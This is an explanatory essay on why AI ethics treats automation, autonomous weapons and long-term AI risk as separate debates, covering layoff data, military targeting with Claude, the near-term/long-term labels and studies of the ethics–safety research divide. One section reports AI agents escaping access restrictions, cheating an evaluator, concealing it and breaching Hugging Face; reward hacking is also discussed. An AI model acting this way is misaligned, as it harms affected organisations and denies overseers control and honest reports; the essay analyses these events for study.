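# Why AI ethics treats automation, weapons and long-term risk separately, and what an integrated approach would require

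## Three debates about one technology

There are three largely separate ethical debates about artificial intelligence (AI). The oldest is about automation, in which AI takes over work, or decisions about people, that humans used to handle. Another is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The third is about catastrophes, including human extinction, that very capable AI systems might cause. Different scholars, campaigners and public bodies deal with each debate.

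For a long time, there was little technical reason to object to this arrangement. Software that ranked job applicants could not pick out a military target, and the superhuman machines described in writing about AI catastrophe did not exist. Now a single product can be relevant to all three debates, because general-purpose AI models can be used for many tasks, including office work, military analysis and AI research. Examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Grok from xAI.

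### Automation

When AI takes over a task, some people gain, and others may lose a wage or a career. The moral question is what employers and governments owe the people who lose. A related question is what a person can demand when a program, rather than an official or a manager, turns down their loan, job application or benefit claim.

Economists were arguing about machines and jobs well before AI. John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. The debate about automated decisions is more recent. A public example came in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that a program used in American courts wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders far more often than white ones. Two years later the computer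 scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

Labour ministries, employment law and collective bargaining handle the question of jobs. Discrimination law and data-protection authorities handle much of the question of decisions. None of these institutions was created for AI.

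US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 28% of the cuts to AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) puts the number attributed to AI at 20,992, more than sixteen times October's, and the total from January to November at 142,393. Consumer-goods makers and insurers drove much of the November rise, whereas earlier waves had come mostly from technology companies. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

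These figures need care because employers supply the reasons themselves, and a company may well prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an October report in the trade publication Human Resources Director, said the labour data did not support employers' claims that AI was behind the layoffs. Blumenfeld counted 41% fewer announced cuts in the year to November than in the same months of 2025. So AI accounts for a growing share of announced cuts, but the total is falling. CFi.CN reports that several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, though people early in their careers have fared worse.

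### Autonomous weapons

The debate over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine may decide to kill someone, and who is responsible if it kills the wrong person. In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be blamed for such a death. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that a system causes and for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Around the same time, the roboticist Noel Sharkey began warning the public about armed robots, while another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, argued that a well-built one might obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the next year a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

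The argument has stayed roughly the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) bases the case for autonomy on consequences, arguing that it is morally awkward to forbid precise and consistent machines if they would kill fewer innocent people. Opponents reply that present systems behave unpredictably, and that the law of war depends on judgements of context that programmers have struggled to put into code. They also argue that weapons that spare soldiers weaken the resistance a government faces at home when it must send soldiers to die.

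Weapons can be autonomous to different degrees. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) notes that naval mines exploded on contact in the nineteenth century and that air-defence systems such as the American Patriot have long had fully automatic modes. AI adds the ability to recognise a target. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, some drones use AI to find their targets because jamming has cut the radio link to the pilot.

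Disarmament diplomats lead the debate on autonomous weapons. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 talks ended with an agreement to continue for two more years. Activists told its reporters that some armies had already used drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet widely.

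### Long-term risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers usually call such risks from advanced AI, along with those of lesser catastrophes, "long-term risk", regardless of when they think the harm might occur. The moral question is how much people alive today should spend or give up to reduce the chance of an outcome that nobody has ever observed and nobody could undo. The risk also raises a question of consent, because the few companies that build the most capable systems impose it on everyone else.

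Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this debate to two writers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that the arrival of an AI far beyond human ability could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that the work of making it go well therefore has to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further: he holds that any such system built with current methods would escape control and wipe out humanity. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned parts of this worry into engineering. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, named five problems that one could study in ordinary systems:

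- preventing harmful side effects;
- preventing "reward hacking", where a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted;
- supervising systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check in full;
- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping it reliable in conditions unlike those of its training.

The public campaign came later, in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. That autumn Britain set up the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and other governments followed. Developers do much of the remaining work under their own safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what precautions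 it will take if it finds them. These institutions are much newer and less developed than those of employment law.

One old fear in this debate is that AI might speed up its own development until people could no longer follow it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic states that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Reuters reports the company's own figures in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*: Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from 1% in March, though it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. A rise that large in five months still makes it hard to treat the subject as remote. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, gave a broader warning in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific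 panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He said that science cannot at present guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in malicious hands.

### Two camps, three debates

People who follow AI in the news have probably seen a simpler picture, with two research communities on opposing sides. AI ethics works on fairness, accountability, transparency and present social harm, while AI safety works on misaligned, misused or uncontrollable advanced AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a continuing struggle between the two over attention, funding and influence on policy. The names are slightly misleading, because AI safety also rests on moral arguments and plenty of AI ethics research is about keeping people safe.

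AI safety and AI ethics researchers mean different things by "alignment", which is broadly the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to see it as a control problem and treat alignment as a property that one can test and verify. Ethics researchers ask whose values the system serves, which makes alignment a question of justice. Some people count alignment as a third camp, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes, while others place it inside AI ethics or AI safety.

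Neither camp focuses much on weapons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers from the two communities and identified each one's most distinctive concerns. For AI ethics, these include racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions. For AI safety, they include self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents. Autonomous weapons are on neither list, nor are they among the seven kinds of risk that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as common ground. The people who debate such weapons professionally are mostly international lawyers, military ethicists and diplomats.

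Work is a more mixed case, because AI ethics researchers do study it, especially the management of employees by algorithm and the conditions of crowdworkers who label data for piece rates. But whether AI will lower wages, how fast displaced workers find new jobs and who should pay for their retraining are questions for labour economists, unions and ministries, most of whom have no stake in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Reconciling those two fields, as many people recommend, would therefore still leave out the debate about weapons and much of the debate about work.

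Some people and institutions address more than one of these debates. ABC News quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, among the critics of the November weapons talks. The UN panel's preliminary report covers economic effects, security and human rights together.

### One model, three uses

Claude is the clearest example of the overlap. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports an anonymous US defence official's claim that twenty minutes at home with Claude produced as much work as four hours on government computers. This is one person's estimate, and saving time doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs, but an employer who believed it might reconsider how many such officials the office needs.

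The American armed forces used the same model, Claude, to help choose targets. They ran it inside the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir. Maven's algorithms pick out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence, and planners used Claude to sort the results and set priorities. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran in February 2026, or about one every minute and a half. An Iran-linked adversary also tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to an Anthropic report described in CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Anthropic measured the third use, AI research, at 26%.

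The military use does not quite fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The scholar writing for Georgia Tech classes Claude in Maven as decision support, because people make the final choice. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, questions how meaningful that choice is at such speed, and told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a proposed target is legitimate. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI; the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Such a system can raise the moral problem of autonomous weapons without belonging to the category the Geneva talks address. It may also fall outside general AI law, which often exempts military or national security uses.

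The model may not be exactly the same, since armed forces may run specially tuned versions on closed networks. But the supplier and most of the underlying technology are the same, and a decision about one use can spread to others. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on allowing "all lawful purposes", declared the company a supply-chain risk and, by Vincent's account, had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by September 2026. ChatGPT and Grok took over in Maven. A dispute about weapons and surveillance therefore determined which AI many analysts and clerks could use for other tasks.

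None of this proves that the three debates belong together. An arms negotiator and a labour inspector need different knowledge, and a weapons treaty will not provide an income for a clerk who has lost a job to software. Separate institutions can each develop expertise in one area. Whether the separation is a sensible division of labour or a mistake depends on how often a decision in one domain changes the risks in another when nobody is responsible for noticing.

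## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People who want to keep the debates about AI separate usually cite timing. People are already losing jobs and being refused loans because of software, whereas a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would come later, if it came at all. Writers on the subject therefore call the issues "near-term" and "long-term", which implies that they can be sorted by when they occur.

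The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are not clearly defined. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions and found that authors often define one term on a different scale from the other. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, used "near-term" for the issues society is "grappling with today", but defined long-term issues by how advanced the technology would have to be. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), contrasted "immediate or imminent challenges" with concerns that are "less certain". An issue can be both immediate and uncertain, so this contrast doesn't divide the field in two either.

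### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone found four separate questions behind the two labels:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue involve the AI systems of today, or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does society feel the effects at once, or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** do researchers understand the issue fairly well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

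Each is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives, because they are reasons a researcher might choose one subject over another. They also conflict, since working on the largest possible harms usually means accepting more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict causes much of the divide.

Considering capabilities separately from impacts reveals a neglected subject, the long-term effects of present technology. A program that unfairly denies people credit could widen inequality for generations without any further advance in AI. Most of Prunkl and Whittlestone's own research was in roughly this area, because so few others were working on it.

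Treating the dimensions as one also leads people to argue about different questions without noticing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume they would arrive soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, did address that disagreement when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

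The table places five issues on the four dimensions. The placements are rough, and people with different views of AI progress would move some of them.

| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Today's systems for some tasks, better ones for most work | Now, perhaps for decades | High for particular layoffs, low for mass unemployment | From one lost wage to social upheaval |
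| Biased automated decisions | Today's systems, often simple ones | Now, with effects that can last a lifetime | High | Grave for the person, seldom catastrophic for society |
| Autonomous weapons | Today's systems | Now, with possible wider wars later | High for single strikes, low for mass killing by swarms | From one wrongful death to a global catastrophe |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Today's systems | Now | High for break-ins, lower for a collapse of essential services | From stolen files to a national emergency |
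| Loss of control | Today's systems for brief episodes, better ones for severe cases | Now for brief episodes, unknown for severe cases | High for brief episodes, disputed for severe cases | From minor damage to extinction |

Only biased decisions stay near one end of the certainty scale. Job loss is the most surprising row, because almost everyone calls it "near-term". Individual layoffs are near-term by any measure, but mass unemployment caused by AI is, for now, a forecast. *Astra* (2026), a catalogue of 37 classes of AI risk in India's public digital services, leaves out economy-wide job losses because economic models project them but nobody can yet verify them in present deployments. It also leaves out existential risk as too speculative for India's present use of AI.

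How extreme a risk is depends on more than the number of victims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a risk catastrophic if humanity could eventually recover from it, and existential if it could not. An attack that blacked out a continent for a month would be catastrophic but not existential by this standard.

### Baum's factions

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, sorted people rather than issues in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called those who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who think it should go to AI that might transform the world "futurists".

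He then noticed that each faction contains two different sorts of people. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence, which was the field's original dream. Others start from ethics. They argue that if every life counts equally, and far more people may live in the future than live now, then even a small chance of ruining that future matters enormously. Among presentists, many researchers avoid talk of the distant future because it's untestable and might damage their reputations, and they may have little interest in society. Other presentists are critics such as Kate Crawford, who worried in 2016 that talk of an existential threat was distracting people from discrimination by algorithms.

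So Baum proposed a different division. "Intellectualists" want to develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists" want to develop it for its effects on society. Crawford and Bostrom land on the same side of this line. Baum suggested that societalists of both kinds could work together on three things:

- **Norms:** making it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work.
- **Technical research:** studying problems that matter at any level of capability. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper on reward hacking and similar faults. One of its authors, Dario Amodei, thought it made the near-term/long-term distinction unnecessary.
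- **Policy:** building up expertise and institutions now that governments could use later on more advanced systems.

The plan assumes that researchers who try to benefit society tend to succeed, which Baum openly acknowledges. He also expects the new norms to last, as norms against slavery and racism have, so that people who learn to care about today's AI will still care when more powerful systems arrive. And he treats disagreement over which harms matter most as ordinary politics that people can settle by bargaining.

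The first assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they build AI for the benefit of humanity, yet some presentists and some futurists criticize them. Societalists' good intentions didn't lead them to agree about weapons either. Ronald Arkin defended armed robots on humanitarian grounds, while other societalists campaigned to ban them. The plan is also mainly about AI researchers and policy specialists, but employers decide whom to lay off and armed forces decide which weapons to buy.

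### Autonomous weapons

Prunkl and Whittlestone found autonomous weapons on lists of near-term issues, next to biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. They belong there if issues are sorted by capability. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They complain that these weapons get less attention than superintelligence, although worrying about them requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Yet the harm they fear is large, because they think countries will start wars more readily when machines do the fighting.

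The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* imagined swarms of small drones that hunt people down. Some viewers objected that it distracted from the real danger, self-improving AI, reversing the usual complaint that long-term risks distract from near-term ones. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* addressed this dispute by setting out the conditions under which such weapons could cause a global catastrophe. Drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences would have to lag behind, and armed forces would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon able to kill civilians. General AI would also have to arrive late compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing. The paper concludes that swarms alone are unlikely to become an existential risk.

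Under the last condition, the catastrophe depends on advanced AI being slow to arrive, which conflicts with equating catastrophe with advanced AI. The term "autonomous weapons" covers both a drone that has already killed someone and a swarm that might one day kill millions, and a single label can't describe the evidence for both.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, had broken into its infrastructure. The agent came from OpenAI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI investigated the episode in a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the panel's own summary, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past restrictions on their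 access between May and July, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the agents' individual steps.

The known damage was small. In a blog post quoted by Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached "several credentials" and some internal datasets. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the breach as an incident rather than a hazard because it caused actual harm. It adds that OpenAI failed to notice for days.

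*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous system. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel drew the immediate lesson that OpenAI and Hugging Face had a familiar computer security problem, in which people overlook basic precautions. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

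The panel, whose mandate covers only non-military AI, did not predict severe loss of control or estimate how likely it is or when it might happen. It also did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because the fact that people stopped these agents doesn't show they could stop more capable ones.

This event was near-term on all four dimensions, since it involved existing systems and caused immediate, well-documented and fairly minor harm. But people who study long-term risk had warned about this behaviour for years. Loss of control also does not happen on a single date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* grades it from warning level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to level 5, where the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised.

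Some AI ethics researchers interpret the event differently. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did not fail technically. In their account, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and blocked the legitimate ways of reaching it, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They object to describing agents as if they had motives, and think such language takes the blame away from the company.

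Their criticism is partly right, since the panel also found that people had overlooked basic security. But it doesn't remove the panel's worry, because a company can be negligent in testing a system whose behaviour it doesn't know how to control, and the negligence is worse if the system is more capable. Both sides agree about when the incident happened and broadly about what happened, but disagree about what kind of evidence it is.

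### Dates, evidence or values?

The distinction is no longer a good guide to when harms are expected. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may cause serious harm within a decade or may already be doing so. They add that "near-term" can sound belittling and "long-term" can sound like self-praise. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, wants to drop the terms. He writes that as late as 2021 people tended to expect transformative AI to be decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years.

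Some of the disagreement is still about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. Someone who believes that but thinks the next few decades are safe disagrees with Yudkowsky more about when to worry than about whether to worry.

The labels are better understood as marking a difference in evidence. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman interview podcast and break each one into definitions, present facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the root of each contradiction, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the pair settled all the others.

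| Root of the disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will spread or the losses will correct themselves. Their disagreement is also partly moral, since it concerns what society owes the people who lose from a change that benefits most others.

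In these figures, the supposedly near-term debate and the supposedly long-term one are both mostly about forecasts and causes. However, the study covers only the guests of a single podcast, and language models had to infer many of the values that speakers left unstated. It also compares people who are worried about a risk with people who aren't. Two people could agree on every probability and still rank the risks differently, and values would matter most in that case.

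Bristow and colleagues do find a difference in values between the camps. AI safety research tends to express a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics research prioritizes those who are worst off now. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects the dispute to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. The paper suggests that if the arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, poverty, global health and climate change may deserve more attention.

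People can worry about extinction without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Most people who reject that conclusion would reject the 1%, which is a disagreement about evidence. The remaining dispute over values is narrower and harder, and concerns how much weight to give a probability that nobody can check relative to the needs of a person who is suffering now.

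The best defence of keeping the distinction starts from this difficulty. Tucker and colleagues argue that society can hold companies liable for misconduct without first settling a scientific dispute about catastrophe. The UN brief concedes that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood of outcomes such as extinction. A court can ask who caused a breach and who should pay for it, but it can't do much with a forecast. *Astra* is likewise useful to regulators and auditors because it ties each class of risk to a concrete event and a specific harm. If established and speculative harms had to go through the same procedure, a company accused of discrimination might be able to use uncertainty about future harms to avoid liability.

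This defence is compatible with concern about long-term risk. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take risks on every timescale seriously but want the public debate to concentrate on accountability. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, likewise advise separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk. Someone can think that loss of control is a real danger and still object to how much the companies that warn of it influence policy.

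Still, the defence justifies separating proven harms from unproven ones. Jobs, weapons and loss of control each involve both kinds, so it doesn't justify putting any of these subjects entirely on one side. Liability is also limited, as the UN brief acknowledges, because some losses would be too large for any single firm to cover. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face for a break-in, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to sue or compensate, so protection against it has to come from rules that apply before the harm is proven.

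## How far apart the research communities are, and why

Two recent studies measured how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers write papers together and read one another's work. Both found that few papers combine the fields, but the headline figures probably overstate how far apart the researchers are.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that used one of the terms but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers with only safety terms counted as safety, and those with only ethics terms counted as ethics. Just 9.5% of the 6,442 had both and counted as mixed.

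Next they built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one. They report that 83.1% of the links connect people in the same community.

Some links would stay inside a community even if authors ignored the divide when choosing collaborators. Roytburg and Miller don't report what share would, but their other results imply it. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are internal, as are 83.1% of links overall. These percentages fit a network of just two groups, in which safety researchers account for about 55% of link ends. Random mixing would then keep about half of the links (0.55² + 0.45²) inside a group, well below the actual 83.1%.

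However, the network has only two groups, and 51% of its authors are mixed, so they don't fit neatly into either. An author becomes mixed by writing a single mixed paper, or one paper on each side. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated mixed authors when they counted links. They can't have left them out, because any paper that a safety author and an ethics author wrote together would make at least one of them mixed, and no links between the groups would remain. Most likely they put each mixed author on the side where most of that person's work lay.

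If so, the 83.1% measures how often people who lean towards one field write with others who lean the same way. It doesn't show that they stay out of the other field. The method also creates part of the result, because a joint paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it. If two people have two papers each, including one they wrote together, that joint paper is half of the evidence for each person's label.

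The 51% figure could mean that half of the regular researchers already work on both sides, which would make "schism", Roytburg and Miller's word, too strong. But it could also reflect word choice. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so someone who studies only how a model reaches its decisions can be classified as mixed for using terms from both lists. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

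Roytburg and Miller's other headline finding is that about 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results the 5% refers to authors, not papers. To compute the figure, they took pairs of one safety and one ethics author, found the shortest chain of co-authors between them, and counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors. For comparison, they repeated the count on random networks with the same links but shuffled safety and ethics labels, and on others with rewired links but the same number of co-authors for each author.

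| Measure | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% | Not given |

The 88.1% is much less striking beside the 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whichever field they belong to. Roytburg and Miller also call the bridges fragile, because the top 1% carry no chains once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same thing happens in both random networks.

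The last row is better evidence of a gap, since fewer safety–ethics pairs are within five links of each other than chance would produce. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher is slightly less likely to be within five links of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher. AI ethics therefore looks more like a set of scattered groups than a single camp. At seven links, the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

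Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads or cites whom, and the data from the twelve conferences exclude journals and the preprints in which much safety research first appears.

### Who engages with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers mainly by where they came from. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences, since both began in 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

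They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. "Integration" is how far it combines the concerns of both in one framework. Treating scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high on each scale gives four modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

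| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In coexistence, researchers mention the other field's concerns alongside their own without discussing what its members think. In bridging, they address the disagreement and try to build something both sides can use. For example, some researchers apply reward modelling, a safety technique for teaching a system what people prefer, to the ethical question of whose preferences should count. In confrontation, they reject the other field's framing. Some ethics researchers, for instance, argue that fears about loss of control depend on abilities that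 deployed systems often lack.

Overall, 95.4% of the papers fall under disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on how a robot should handle a faulty sensor would get the lowest score on both scales because its authors had no reason to bring up the other field. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, where such cases must be common. The 95.4% therefore mostly measures specialisation.

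Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, so ignorance or indifference is widespread. Fewer than 1% of papers are openly hostile, although ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. These figures may understate the hostility, because much of the quarrel takes place on social media and in online forums, which neither study covers.

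The smaller counts are uncertain, so little can be concluded from the difference between 72 papers and 59. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

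They also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- systems whose workings people can't explain;
- systems built to the wrong specification;
- poor benchmarks, and results that others can't reproduce;
- weak governance;
- secrecy about training data;
- data that differs from what the system saw in training;
- malicious use.

The two fields often ask different questions about the same problem. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on patients in another country. A safety researcher would ask whether the model still works, and an ethics researcher would ask whether it now works worse for some patients than for others. The hospital needs to know both, and could find out with one set of tests.

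Researchers who engage with the other field seldom reject its concerns or remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another language model to record the positions taken in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. Across 1,254 coded passages, authors supported a concern or remedy in 71%, accepted it with conditions in 26% and rejected it in only 1.4%. However, nobody checked this coding against independent human judgement.

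Neither study treats research on weapons or on work as a separate community. Roytburg and Miller put "AI weaponization" and "AI arms race" on the safety list, and "meaningful human control", "job automation" and "labor rights" on the ethics list. A paper about control over armed drones could therefore count as ethics, safety or mixed, depending on its wording. Military lawyers and labour economists mostly publish elsewhere, so no one has measured how far they are from the ethics and safety camps. They are probably further from both camps than the camps are from each other, because the two camps at least share conferences.

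### Why they grew apart

Neither study tests why the communities are separate, but several causes are plausible. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on biased algorithms, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory, but many of its current members come from a community that formed around preventing human extinction.

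People's professional training affects what they see as the cause of a failure. If a hiring program prefers men, a safety researcher is likely to say that its designers gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to say that the program learned from decades of unequal hiring, and to ask why the company wanted to automate the choice. A labour lawyer might ask whether the rejected applicant can sue. These responses are compatible, but they lead to different research projects.

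Funding is split along similar lines. Much of the money for AI safety has come from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Ford and MacArthur foundations were among the funders that helped Timnit Gebru start the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding and lobbying may be the main cause of open confrontation, but they didn't measure either. Money is also a reason for the complaint that long-term risk distracts people from present harm.

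Conferences and journals keep the groups apart once they have formed. Young researchers need publications that senior people in their field will recognise, and a paper written for both groups may satisfy neither set of reviewers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to solve this problem, but Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their study for its members, complain that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

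The communities also accept different kinds of evidence. Safety researchers often attack a system to see whether they can make it fail, a practice called red-teaming. Ethics researchers audit systems already in use and study the people affected. Red-teaming can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but the failures it finds may never occur outside the laboratory. Audits document real harm, usually too late to prevent it. Lawyers who work on weapons rely on treaties and the conduct of states, and labour economists use data on wages and employment.

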